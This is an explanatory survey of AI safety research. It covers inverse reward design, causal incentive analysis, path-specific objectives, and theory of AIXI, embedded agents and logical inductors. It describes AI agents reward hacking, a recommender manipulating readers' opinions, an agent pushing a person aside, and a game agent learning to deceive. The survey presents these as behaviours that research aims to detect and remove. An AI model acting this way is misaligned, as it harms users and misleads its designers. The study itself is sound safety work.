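A planner that maximises expected value takes the shortcut. A literal robot whose proxy gave lava a weight of 0 would do the same, so inference has not changed the route. A planner that maximises the worst case goes around the lava. Its route scores 2 points less than the shortcut if lava is harmless and 12 less if lava is valuable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one.

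Their planner draws a set of weights wᵢ from the posterior and looks for the trajectory with the best worst case:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of minᵢ (wᵢ·φ(ξ) − cᵢ).

The term cᵢ sets the zero point for each sample, and this choice can change which route the planner chooses. If the robot measures both routes relative to the shortcut, the shortcut is worth 0 under every weight, while the way round is worth +8, −2 or −12. The way round now has the lower worst case, so the planner takes the shortcut through the lava, even though the difference between the routes under each weight is the same as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried the starting state, the average training features, and a measure of the total reward available across all trajectories as zero points. The average training features worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between their training and test maps.

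The planner can also take the worst case once for the whole trajectory or separately at each step. Taking it at each step is more conservative but was much more robust to sampling errors. Suppose lava and ice are both new, their weights are independent and equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10, and the robot draws ten samples. The whole-trajectory planner recognises both dangers only if a single sample gives −10 to both, which happens 69 percent of the time. The step-by-step planner can use the two −10s even if they come from different samples, so it succeeds 97 percent of the time.

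### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested all this in Lavaland, a gridworld with dirt, grass, lava and a target. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps were 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava. There were four versions:

| Version | What the robot observes | Source of the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | One indicator per terrain, including lava | Random weights |
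| Reward hacking | Two sensors with three indicators each | Random weights |
| Hidden features, raw | 50 numbers per cell, whose distribution depends on the terrain | Regression on 1,000 examples of the training terrains |
| Hidden features, classified | Output of a classifier that knows only dirt, grass and target | Fixed values used as weights |

In both hidden-feature versions, the proxy was meant to give +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass.

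The side-effects version is the lava example above. In the reward-hacking version, the two sensors always agree in training, but in the test, one reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass. If the proxy relies on the first sensor, a robot that follows the proxy literally may head for the lava. A proxy that relied on the other sensor would have led to the same behaviour in training, so the posterior includes both possibilities. The real target scores well under both, so the worst-case planner goes there.

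With hidden features, the robot has no indicator for lava. But three familiar terrains only loosely constrain its 50 reward weights, so many sets of weights assign similar rewards to those terrains and different rewards to lava. The worst-case planner avoids lava because of these differences.

The experiments compared two inverse reward design robots, one for each approximation, with a baseline robot that took the proxy reward literally when planning. They measured the fraction of runs in which each robot entered lava. Inverse reward design substantially outperformed the baseline. It reliably avoided lava when the features were simple indicators, and the raw-observation results followed much the same pattern. The classifier version was much harder for every method, partly because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as the target. The published paper shows the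 rates in a bar chart and discusses them without giving figures. Lecture slides from May 2017 include early rates from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which ranged from 1 to 68 percent across methods and conditions.

This is decent evidence that the method makes a robot cautious in places where its proxy is uninformative. It is weaker evidence that the robot was useful, since a robot that never left its starting cell would have had a perfect score. The researchers also didn't compare the method with a simpler rule, such as avoiding anything that looks unlike the training data, so the experiment can't show that the Bayesian inference was necessary. They had picked their planner in a preliminary comparison that used the features of the first two versions, which probably inflates the results for those versions.

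The experiments involved no human designers and used proxies that were random or fixed in advance, so they didn't test whether real designers make mistakes in the way the likelihood assumes. The likelihood treats errors as independent noise, but a person might overlook the same thing every time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left biased designers and studies with people to future work.

The results also provide little evidence about large systems. The program solves planning problems inside its inference loop, which the researchers call a bottleneck, and it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If the true reward is far from every candidate, the inference can't recover it. The researchers give the example of a robot that sees terrain only as red, green and blue values. A weighted sum of those three values probably couldn't capture what Alice wants. *Inverse Reward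 Design* was an oral presentation in the main programme of NIPS 2017.

### Tests with people and with questions

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) did test its method with people. Designers write a separate proxy reward for each training environment, which is easier than finding one that works in all of them. The program treats each proxy as separate evidence about the true reward and multiplies the likelihoods. In the first study, thirty people recruited online used sliders to set reward weights for five gridworlds, first one world at a time and then for all five together. The second study used a seven-joint robot arm moving around a person and fragile objects. Across the two studies, designing separately took 51.4 percent less time on average and led to 69.8 percent less regret in new environments.

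In follow-up tests that varied the number and difficulty of the environments, the advantage shrank to 25.7 percent less time and 43.6 percent less regret. It was greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. Otherwise, the two approaches performed about equally.

The gridworld participants saw the correct path on the screen and had to find weights that reproduced it. This tested how well people can turn a known behaviour into weights, but not whether they would forget about lava. Ratner and colleagues also planned with the average of the posterior, so their results don't show how well the worst-case planner works.

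Another approach is to ask the designer more questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a flight-booking assistant. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight, but her training examples never make her think about overnight flights. Her final proxy shows only which flight she likes best. The program therefore offers her two reward functions, one that picks a $6 overnight flight and one that picks an $8 daytime flight, and learns from her choice that she dislikes flying overnight. It asks whichever question it expects to be most informative. Questions with few options also make the normalising term quick to compute, because the sum covers only the reward functions on offer.

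In simulations, as few as five answers to small questions, even randomly chosen ones, led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Choosing the questions actively did better still, and often recovered the true reward completely. The tests used sets of 100 flights and a 10 × 10 gridworld, and a program answered in Alice's place according to the likelihood the method assumes. Mindermann and colleagues note that answers to their questions can't be used to infer the weight of a feature that is absent from training, so the original lava problem remains. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) continues this work in a 12 × 12 gridworld.

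### Recent uses and rivals

All these methods assume that the proxy works well in training. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, object that this assumption is often false. If a designer rewards the average speed of traffic, for example, the cars may learn to block the on-ramps. When that happens in training, inverse reward design makes things worse, because it treats the blocked ramps as evidence of what the designer wanted.

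Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method keeps the proxy reward and learns a correction to add to it. It repeatedly trains a policy on the corrected reward and collects comparisons between that policy's trajectories and those of a reference policy. If the original proxy ranked a pair wrongly, the method favors lowering the reward of the worse trajectory over raising that of the better one, because most reward hacking comes from rewards that are too high. In experiments on a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, which also used simulated human answers, the method matched or beat every alternative they tried, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed substantially fewer comparisons.

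Two papers from 2026 also treat the written reward as only a proxy. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* weakens learning updates where the proxy is likely to be wrong, so it applies caution during training rather than during planning. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* is theoretical and assumes that the proxy is independent of the environment given the true reward. This assumption removes the evidence that inverse reward design relies on, which is the environment where the designer tried out the proxy.

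Other recent work infers objectives from behaviour instead of a written reward. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to clarify ambiguous instructions to a robot in light of demonstrations. In tests that included a real robot, it outperformed earlier language-based methods by up to 15 percent with up to 4.7 times less data. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), which cites inverse reward design, uses Bayesian inference to estimate a distribution over the objectives that a language model is implicitly optimising, and narrows that distribution over successive rounds of evidence.

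## How does incentive analysis give checkable answers without training an agent?

In incentive analysis, the analyst works out what a capable agent would do to earn the reward defined by a given reward function, rather than what its designer probably wanted, as in inverse reward design. This requires only a diagram of the decision problem, so the analyst doesn't have to train an agent and usually doesn't have to supply any numbers.

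The drawing is a causal influence diagram, which has chance, decision and utility nodes. An arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects, and an arrow into a decision node means that the agent sees the variable at the arrow's start before it decides. The arrows never form a loop, and none leaves a utility node. To calculate the agent's best policy, a modeller would also have to specify how each variable depends on its causes. A diagram with those details added is called a model, and countless models can share the same diagram.

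### Four incentives and their tests

Everitt and colleagues define four incentives for problems with a single decision, which can be the choice of a policy for a whole MDP.

| Incentive on a variable X | Meaning | Test on the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The agent could do better if it saw X before deciding | With an arrow added from X to the decision, X is informative about a utility that the decision affects, given the decision and the agent's other observations |
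| Response incentive | Every optimal policy responds to changes in X | A directed path runs from X to the decision in the pruned diagram |
| Value of control | The agent could do better if it could also set X | A directed path runs from X to a utility in the pruned diagram |
| Instrumental control incentive | The agent's decision affects its utility by way of X | A directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility |

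A directed path follows the arrows forwards. The pruned diagram leaves out the arrows from observations that fail the information test and so can't help the agent.

The information test uses d-separation, which includes paths that run against the arrows, because an effect is evidence of its cause. A path normally carries no information if the agent knows a variable in the middle of it. But where two arrows on the path point into the same variable, knowing that variable lets information through. If rain and a sprinkler can both wet a lawn, rain is no evidence about the sprinkler until somebody sees that the lawn is wet.

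Decision theorists describe the value of control as the most that someone should pay a wizard to set a variable. An agent might gain a lot from having the wizard set a variable that the agent cannot affect itself. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), an early version of this work, therefore argues that a control incentive should cover only variables that the agent can influence, because the concept is meant to predict behaviour.

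Everitt and colleagues prove that all four tests are sound and complete. Soundness means that if a variable fails the test, no model with that diagram has the incentive, whatever its numbers. Completeness means that if a variable passes, at least one model with that diagram has the incentive, though a particular model may not. This means no sound test based on the arrows alone could rule out more variables.

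The soundness proof for instrumental control is short. If no directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility, then either the decision can't change X or X can't change the utility, so the agent gains nothing through X. To prove completeness, Everitt and colleagues take any diagram that has such a path and construct a model in which the agent's influence on X affects its utility.

The university's grade predictor shows how value of information differs from a response incentive. The predictor receives applicants' gender and high school. Race affects which school they attended, and the school affects their education. Once the predictor has the school, adding race would not improve its prediction, so race has no value of information. Race does have a response incentive, because an accurate predictor has to use the school, and race affects the school. Everitt and colleagues prove that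 a sensitive attribute has a response incentive exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair, meaning that a change in the attribute would change some decisions. Hiding the school from the predictor removes this incentive, but knowing race would then improve the prediction, so the designers would have to watch for other data that reveal it.

### A recommender worked by hand

Suppose that a website's recommender chooses posts to maximise clicks, and that the posts can change readers' opinions. The diagram has five nodes and six arrows:

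- The reader's original opinion affects the site's model of the reader and the reader's later opinion.
- The recommender sees the model before it chooses posts.
- The posts affect the later opinion and the clicks.
- The later opinion affects the clicks.

The model of the reader is evidence of the original opinion, which affects the later opinion, which affects the clicks. The recommender observes neither opinion, so this path carries information and observing the model is useful. Observing the original opinion would be useful for the same reason. The model and the original opinion both have directed paths to the decision, so both can have a response incentive. Every variable has a directed path to the clicks, but only the later opinion and the clicks come after the decision.

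| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinion | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model of the reader | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Later opinion | – | No | Yes | Yes |
| Clicks | – | No | Yes | Yes |

The dashes mark consequences of the decision, which the recommender can't see in advance.

The instrumental control incentive on the later opinion is the dangerous one. Suppose calm posts leave a reader calm and angry posts make a reader angry. A calm reader clicks on 50 percent of calm posts and 40 percent of angry ones, while an angry reader clicks on 80 percent of angry posts. The recommender does best by showing angry posts, which get an 80 percent click rate. If it showed the same angry posts but the reader stayed as calm as calm posts would have left them, the rate would be only 40 percent. The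 formal definition uses this comparison. We hold the decision fixed, give X (here, the reader's mood) the value it would have had under another decision, and check whether expected utility changes. If mood had no effect on clicking, expected utility would not change, even though the diagram passes the test.

Everitt and colleagues remove the incentive by changing the recommender's objective to predicted clicks. A separately trained system calculates these from the posts and the model of the reader's original opinion. The posts still affect the reader's later opinion, but no arrow leads from that opinion to the utility, so it loses its value of control and instrumental control incentive. The recommender still benefits from choosing posts that the reader would like. In the numerical example, it shows calm posts because their predicted click rate is 50 percent, compared with 40 percent for the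 alternative. Observing the original opinion also no longer helps the recommender, because that opinion affects predicted clicks only through the model, which the recommender already observes.

This works only if the prediction is about the reader as they were before seeing the posts. Everitt and colleagues suggest predicting how many clicks each post would get if the site offered only that post.

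A computer can run these tests almost instantly. To find every variable with an instrumental control incentive, a program follows the arrows forwards from the decision and backwards from the utilities, and keeps the variables reached both ways. Neither search needs to cross an arrow more than once. Pruning takes one d-separation check per observation, and each check is about as quick. Calculating an optimal policy can take much longer, because the program has to choose an action for every combination of observations. Twenty yes-or-no observations add only twenty arrows to the diagram, but they have about a million combinations.

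*PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) presents a Python library for such diagrams, built on an existing package for probabilistic graphs. The Causal Incentives project's documentation for the library lists functions that check the graphical criteria and compute optimal policies. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) uses the library for diagrams with several agents.

The 2021 AAAI paper by Everitt and colleagues contains no experiment, so it fits the acceptance hypothesis only if a fast graphical test counts as a tractable solution.

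### When the diagram misleads

The tests require an accurate diagram, so somebody has to know which variables cause which. Everitt and colleagues accept this, but reply that many of the arrows follow from how the designers build the agent and its objective. That is a good answer for the arrow from the posts to the predicted clicks, but it helps less with how posts change a reader's opinions, which no designer chooses. The definitions also assume that the agent has found an optimal policy. Everitt and colleagues concede that the tests can't compare the strength of two incentives, and that relationships that change over time are hard to represent in causal diagrams.

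Even a diagram with the right arrows can mislead. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) returns to the redesigned recommender (Everitt is an author of both papers). Suppose the site trains its click predictor on past data, as sites commonly do, and an earlier recommender showed angry posts. Those posts had already made the readers in the data angry, so the predictor may expect an 80 percent click rate for angry posts. The new recommender then shows angry posts too, although its diagram contains no incentive to influence opinions.

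Kenton and colleagues expose this kind of dependence by giving every variable a second node, which represents the rule that produces its value. In the recommender example, the rule for how posts change opinions affects the rule for predicted clicks, which affects the recommender's policy. They conclude that the incentive tests are reliable only when no rule except an agent's policy depends on another rule. They think this assumption is often reasonable.

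The extra nodes also lead to a definition of an agent as something that would change its policy if it knew its actions had different consequences. In one example, a mouse on ice slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and there is a 90 percent chance that the cheese is on the right. If the mouse tries to go right, it finds the cheese 70 percent of the time. If it slipped the wrong way three quarters of the time and knew this, it would try to go left instead. A rock that happens to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would not adapt if someone widened the pipe.

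Kenton and colleagues use this definition to discover the diagram by experiment. For each pair of variables, the experimenter holds everything else fixed, changes one and checks whether the other responds. They prove that their algorithms recover the correct diagram under five assumptions. One of these is that every agent behaves optimally, so the method addresses the objection about the unknown graph by relying on the other questionable assumption. In the basic version, the experimenter may have to try every combination of the remaining variables' values, so each extra yes-or-no variable can double the work. The paper applies the algorithms to worked examples and trains no agents. One example, the assistance game, breaks the assumptions, and the algorithm treats the human and the robot as a single agent because they share a utility.

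Another of their examples answers an objection that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised in 2019. Some reinforcement learning systems combine a critic, which estimates the reward from each action, with an actor, which chooses actions based on those estimates. If the diagram treats only the critic as an agent, neither the state of the world nor the reward lies on a path from the critic's decision to its utility. The test then finds no incentive to influence the world, which is wrong for a system that learns to earn reward. The discovery algorithms produce a diagram with two agents, and the single-agent tests don't apply to it. The test does find the incentive in a coarser diagram that treats the whole system as one agent.

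### Training agents on a redrawn diagram

Everitt and colleagues fixed the recommender by giving it a new objective. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise the idea to any "delicate" part of the world, one that is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. The agent gets credit only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. Designers calculate this by replacing the delicate variables with estimates of their values under a default action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this objective gives the agent no instrumental control incentive on those variables.

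In the first experiment, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. An agent with the new objective takes the long route, because its calculation assumes that the person stays on the short route whatever the agent does. If the person ends up in the river by accident, this agent takes the short route.

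They also trained recommenders in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users grow more interested in whatever they see. Over 100 runs, three versions of the method slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and each added less than 15 percent to the training time. Preferences still drifted, because even random recommendations changed what the simulated users liked. Accurate recommendations changed it faster because they repeated the same topics. The graphical test could establish that the incentive was gone, but measuring the remaining drift required a simulation.

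The method also needs an estimate of what would have happened under the default action. Farquhar and colleagues point out that for effects over more than one time step, a simulator can provide this estimate, but experiments can't without further assumptions.

The same approach has been useful for studying deception. *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, a NeurIPS 2023 paper by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, defines deception using causal diagrams with several agents. One agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the deceiver does not believe it. An agent counts as believing a claim if it acts as though it had seen that the claim was true, and would have acted differently had it seen that the claim was false. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies this definition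 to two small games.

In the first game, a defender is strong with probability 0.9, and an attacker wants to attack only a weak one. The defender gets 2 points for escaping attack, plus 1 for doing what suits its type, which is to defend if strong and retreat if weak. The attacker attacks only if it sees a retreat. An honest defender scores 3 when strong and 1 when weak, or 2.8 on average. One that always defends deceives the attacker when weak and scores 2 instead of 1, which raises its average to 2.9. If training removes the arrow from the defender's action to the attacker's decision, the defender can gain only the point for suiting its type, so it learns to be honest.

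In the second game, the agent can earn points only by influencing the other player, so removing the arrow leaves it with nothing to learn. Sahbane and colleagues also tried shielding, which checks each candidate policy for deception in every possible situation and rejects any that fails. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games. They acknowledge that these policies are easy to work out without training, and that checking every situation might become intractable in larger problems.

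### Recovering the diagram from the agent

A capable agent may already have learned the causal relationships that incentive analysis needs. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that any agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. An observer could recover this model from the agent's decisions.

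Suppose an agent earns a point for predicting correctly whether a patient is ill, and an observer wants to know the probability of illness, p. The observer tells the agent that a doctor will first cure the patient with probability c. The patient will then be ill with probability p(1 − c), so an optimal agent predicts illness as long as this exceeds one half. If the agent switches to predicting health at c = 0.375, then p must be 0.8. The observer can also test a treatment that suppresses a symptom. If the symptom is only an effect of the illness, suppressing it doesn't change the switching point. The proof uses many such switching points to recover the whole causal graph that leads to the utility, along with its probabilities.

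This first theorem assumes an optimal agent and holds for almost all models, except a few with finely tuned parameters. A second theorem assumes only a limit on the agent's regret, which is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible. The recovered model is then approximate and may lack weak causal links. For small regret, its error grows in proportion to the regret. Richens and Everitt also tested the recovery method on simulated data from 1,000 random environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden binary variables, and measured how the errors varied with the regret.

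The theorems cover only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as predictions, though Richens and Everitt expect they can extend them. They offer the result as a reply to people who doubt causal safety methods because causal models are hard to learn. But a designer who wants to check an agent's incentives before training it can't recover the diagram from the agent's behaviour.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents whose actions do change the environment. The agent must be reasonably good at goals that consist of up to n steps in sequence. Let δ be the largest fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible, and let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. An observer can then extract an estimate P̂ from the agent's policy, with an error of

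|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is one half, n is 101 and the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, the error in the estimate is at most 0.1. The observer gets the estimate by giving the agent either-or goals and watching which one it pursues. For example, the agent might have to bet on whether an action will work more than k times in 100 tries. The value of k at which the agent changes its bet shows roughly how often the action works.

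No such procedure works on agents that optimize only for the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove this by constructing such an agent that is optimal whatever the true probabilities are.

The experiment used agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The average error in the recovered probabilities was still low, and it fell at about the rate in the theorem as the agents mastered longer goals. The experiment therefore gives some evidence about agents that the proof does not cover.

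The proof also requires the agent to see the full state of its environment, a restriction that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses. Causal influence diagrams also remain in use. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

Experiments became more common as this line of work moved from AAAI to ICLR and ICML. The 2021 AAAI paper had none, the 2022 AAAI paper trained recommenders, the 2024 ICLR paper ran simulations described mostly in its appendices, and the 2025 ICML paper gave its trained agents a section in the main text. But the first experiments appeared at AAAI, and the change in subject explains the experiments at least as well as the change in venue does. The path-specific objectives in the 2022 paper are a training method,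 so the natural test was to train something, and the world-model proofs in the 2024 and 2025 papers each contain a procedure that someone could run. All four papers share an author, Everitt, and all were accepted, so they can't show whether ICLR or ICML would have rejected the later two without experiments.

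## Which ideal agents cannot be run, and how far from runnable are they?

Incentive analysis requires someone to draw a diagram of the agent's situation first. AIXI doesn't need one because it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, but this generality also makes it impossible to run. Other ideal agents are closer to runnable, and the closest would need only a finite but impractically long search.

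### AIXI

Hutter designed AIXI as a standard for general intelligence, and safety researchers use it as a model of an agent that pursues reward with unlimited ability. At each step, it takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. If it lives for m steps, its action at step t is

aₜ = argmax(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] Σ(p) 2^(−ℓ(p)).

The formula is easiest to read from the right:

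- p is a program that simulates an environment. The last sum includes every program that outputs exactly the percepts e₁ to eₘ in response to the actions a₁ to aₘ, so a program that contradicts the agent's experience drops out.
- ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. The weight 2^(−ℓ(p)) favours short programs, and a program that is ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much.
- The bracket is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life.
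- Each Σ(e) adds up the possible percepts, weighted by the programs that predict them. Each max(a) picks the best action at that point in the future, and the argmax returns the best action now.

Suppose one step remains and only two programs fit the agent's experience (in reality there are always infinitely many). A 10-bit program predicts that going left earns 1 point and going right earns 0. A 12-bit program predicts 0 for left and 3 for right. The shorter program has four times the weight, so its probability is 80 percent. Left is then worth 0.8 points and right 0.6, so AIXI goes left. If the longer program predicted 5 points for right, AIXI would go right instead.

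AIXI is uncomputable because its sum over programs includes some that run forever without printing the next percept, and no general test can identify them. A computer can run all the programs in parallel and add each one's weight once its output matches, which gives a total that rises towards the right value. But predicting the next percept means dividing one such total by another, and the ratio can rise or fall. The predictions are therefore only limit-computable, which means that a program can produce estimates that converge to them but cannot compute how close each estimate is.

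Leike and Hutter also prove directly that no program can be AIXI. Suppose some program were AIXI. Then there would be an environment that runs the same program, gives no reward while the agent copies the program's actions, and gives full reward forever once the agent deviates. This environment is itself a program, so AIXI assigns it some positive weight w. If AIXI follows its own policy, it receives no reward, and the value it expects eventually falls below w. Deviating would be worth at least w, because it brings full reward in an environment whose weight is still at least w. The best action is therefore to deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program always takes the best action.

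If the agent knows which program runs its environment, and that program always produces a next percept, a near-optimal policy is computable, though finding it may be very slow. With two actions and two percepts, planning 20 steps ahead by brute force means checking 4²⁰ futures, or about a trillion.

Exact AIXI is harder to compute than its predictions, partly because actions can tie. If two actions both have a true value of 0.5, the order of their running estimates may keep changing forever, so a program that always takes the action with the higher estimate may never settle. Confirming that two values are exactly equal is harder than finding the larger of two unequal values. An agent that only has to come within 0.01 of the best value can avoid this problem by keeping its current choice until another action's estimate is higher by 0.005. Because the estimates converge, the agent switches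 actions only finitely many times.

The other reason is that the usual definition for an agent with no fixed lifespan counts only rewards from histories that continue forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and the world then ends, while another gives 0.01 and the world continues forever with no more rewards. AIXI chooses the second action. To apply this definition, the agent has to know which programs will produce percepts forever, and no guessing procedure converges on the right answer for every program. Leike and Hutter instead count every reward the agent receives. With both changes, they get a near-optimal AIXI that is limit-computable.

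The proof that the original is not limit-computable uses a specially chosen programming language. This choice matters because AIXI's prior depends on program length. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) covers these results in more detail.

Even a perfect AIXI can fail to learn, because it explores only when exploring looks worthwhile under its prior. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct a limit-computable agent that explores deliberately. Its shortfall from the best possible value, averaged over time, goes to zero.

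### Agents that predict agents like themselves

AIXI's definition places it outside its environment, like a person playing a video game. Its actions affect what it sees, but nothing in the environment can rewrite its policy. A real AI system runs on hardware that it or people could damage, alter or switch off. Safety researchers call the problem of reasoning from inside the world "embedded agency".

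One repair is to have the agent predict its own actions and percepts together, as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call this version joint AIXI and analyse an environment in which every percept copies the action before it. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the correct sequence of percepts falls to zero, whereas for ordinary AIXI it never falls below a fixed positive number.

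The universal prior reserves some probability for the sequence stopping, so its predictions for the next symbol add up to less than 1. Rescaling them to add up to 1 partly fixes the failure, because the agent then learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes. Whether this extends to random environments is an open problem.

The negative result is limited, because no program can generate the harmful action sequences and, as Wyeth and Hutter point out, joint AIXI might never choose one. AIXI's policy is harder to compute than anything its prior includes, so the usual learning guarantees don't apply to it. They therefore treat its actions as if an adversary had picked them.

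The same gap appears when two AIXIs interact. Each one's prior covers only computable environments, but an environment that contains another AIXI isn't computable. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. Each player's beliefs should give positive probability to what the others actually do, even though the others reason about that player in the same way. Adding AIXI to the prior doesn't help, because the best response to the larger prior is again harder to compute than anything in it.

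Reflective oracles solve this problem. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could. A reflective oracle answers whether a given program will output 1 with probability greater than p, even when the program itself consults the oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

The random answers avoid a paradox. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if the oracle always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so the oracle is wrong either way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, where random answers are allowed.

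A fixed-point theorem guarantees that one set of answer probabilities works for all programs at once. Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein proved in 2016 that one such oracle is limit-computable. In outline, a computer takes the first k questions, runs each program for k steps, and searches for a table of rounded answer probabilities that breaks no rule by more than the rounding error. It then extends the table to more questions and more steps, backtracking when a table cannot be extended. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the computer eventually stops changing its answer to any given question, though, as with the halting problem, nobody can tell when that has happened.

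*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses reflective oracles to build a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class. If the players know the game and repeat it forever, they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by changing only their own strategy. Players who don't know the game still converge to an approximate equilibrium, in any computable game, if they use Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs and acting for a while as if it were true. All these strategies are limit-computable.

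This makes AIXI with a reflective oracle easier to approximate than AIXI itself, even though it can reason about more. Wyeth and Hutter consider it an excellent and perhaps underappreciated treatment of embeddedness. But they consider it a serious limitation that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how the agent would treat an opportunity to improve its own reasoning.

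*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* starts from the same oracles but changes what counts as a good decision. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues study also predict themselves, so an agent's choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If an agent believes that its opponent will make the same choice as it does with probability 0.9, its expected score is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points for cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 for defecting. Cooperating is better whenever that probability is above 5/7, or about 71 percent.

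This calculation is wrong in classical game theory, because the agent's choice doesn't cause its opponent's, and defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. Meulemans and colleagues reply that an agent that is part of the world should use everything it knows about the world, including its resemblance to other agents. Their prior gives more probability to worlds where agents resemble each other, because a program that describes two copies of one agent is shorter than one that describes two unrelated agents.

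These agents provably converge to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, where each agent's policy is approximately the best response to its own beliefs. This doesn't guarantee cooperation. An agent's beliefs include how similar it takes the others to be, and the theorem doesn't ensure that the agent is right about what would have happened if it had acted differently.

### Logical inductors

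AIXI and its relatives are uncertain about their environment but never about mathematics, while a real reasoner is uncertain about both. In probability theory, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that it is, so a perfect reasoner has to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Probability theory doesn't cover how someone who hasn't computed the digit yet should reason about it.

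In lecture slides from 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues give a safety reason for filling this gap. Nobody can inspect the code of a highly capable AI system before it exists, so researchers predict its behaviour by assuming that it roughly obeys a theory of good reasoning. Researchers had such theories for choosing actions and for learning from evidence, but none for reasoning with limited computation.

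The solution treats beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30 percent. Every day, the reasoner publishes new prices and a theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements. Traders buy and sell at these prices. Each trader is a program that must produce its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

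A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, where "possible" means consistent with what the theorem prover has established so far. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

Many properties of good reasoning follow from this one condition. Suppose the price of a statement kept moving between 40 and 60 cents forever. A trader could repeatedly buy one share at 40 and sell it at 60, making 20 cents each time and never risking more than the price of one share. The market would be exploitable, so the prices of a logical inductor must converge. If no fast program can predict distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents. At 5 cents, a trader who kept buying would make 5 cents a share on average.

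The market must also handle self-referential statements, such as one that is true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could switch abruptly from buying below 50 cents to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. The definition therefore requires their orders to change continuously with the price, so that at some price between buying and selling they do neither. The random answers of a reflective oracle serve the same purpose.

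Garrabrant and colleagues build the prices for day n in four steps:

1. List the first n trading programs, cutting off any that exceed their time limit.
2. For each program and each budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on, scale down its trades so that it can never lose more than the budget.
3. Add all the trades together, giving program k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). The combined trader can lose at most $2.
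4. Search through lists of prices until one turns up at which the combined trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars today, whichever statements turn out to be true.

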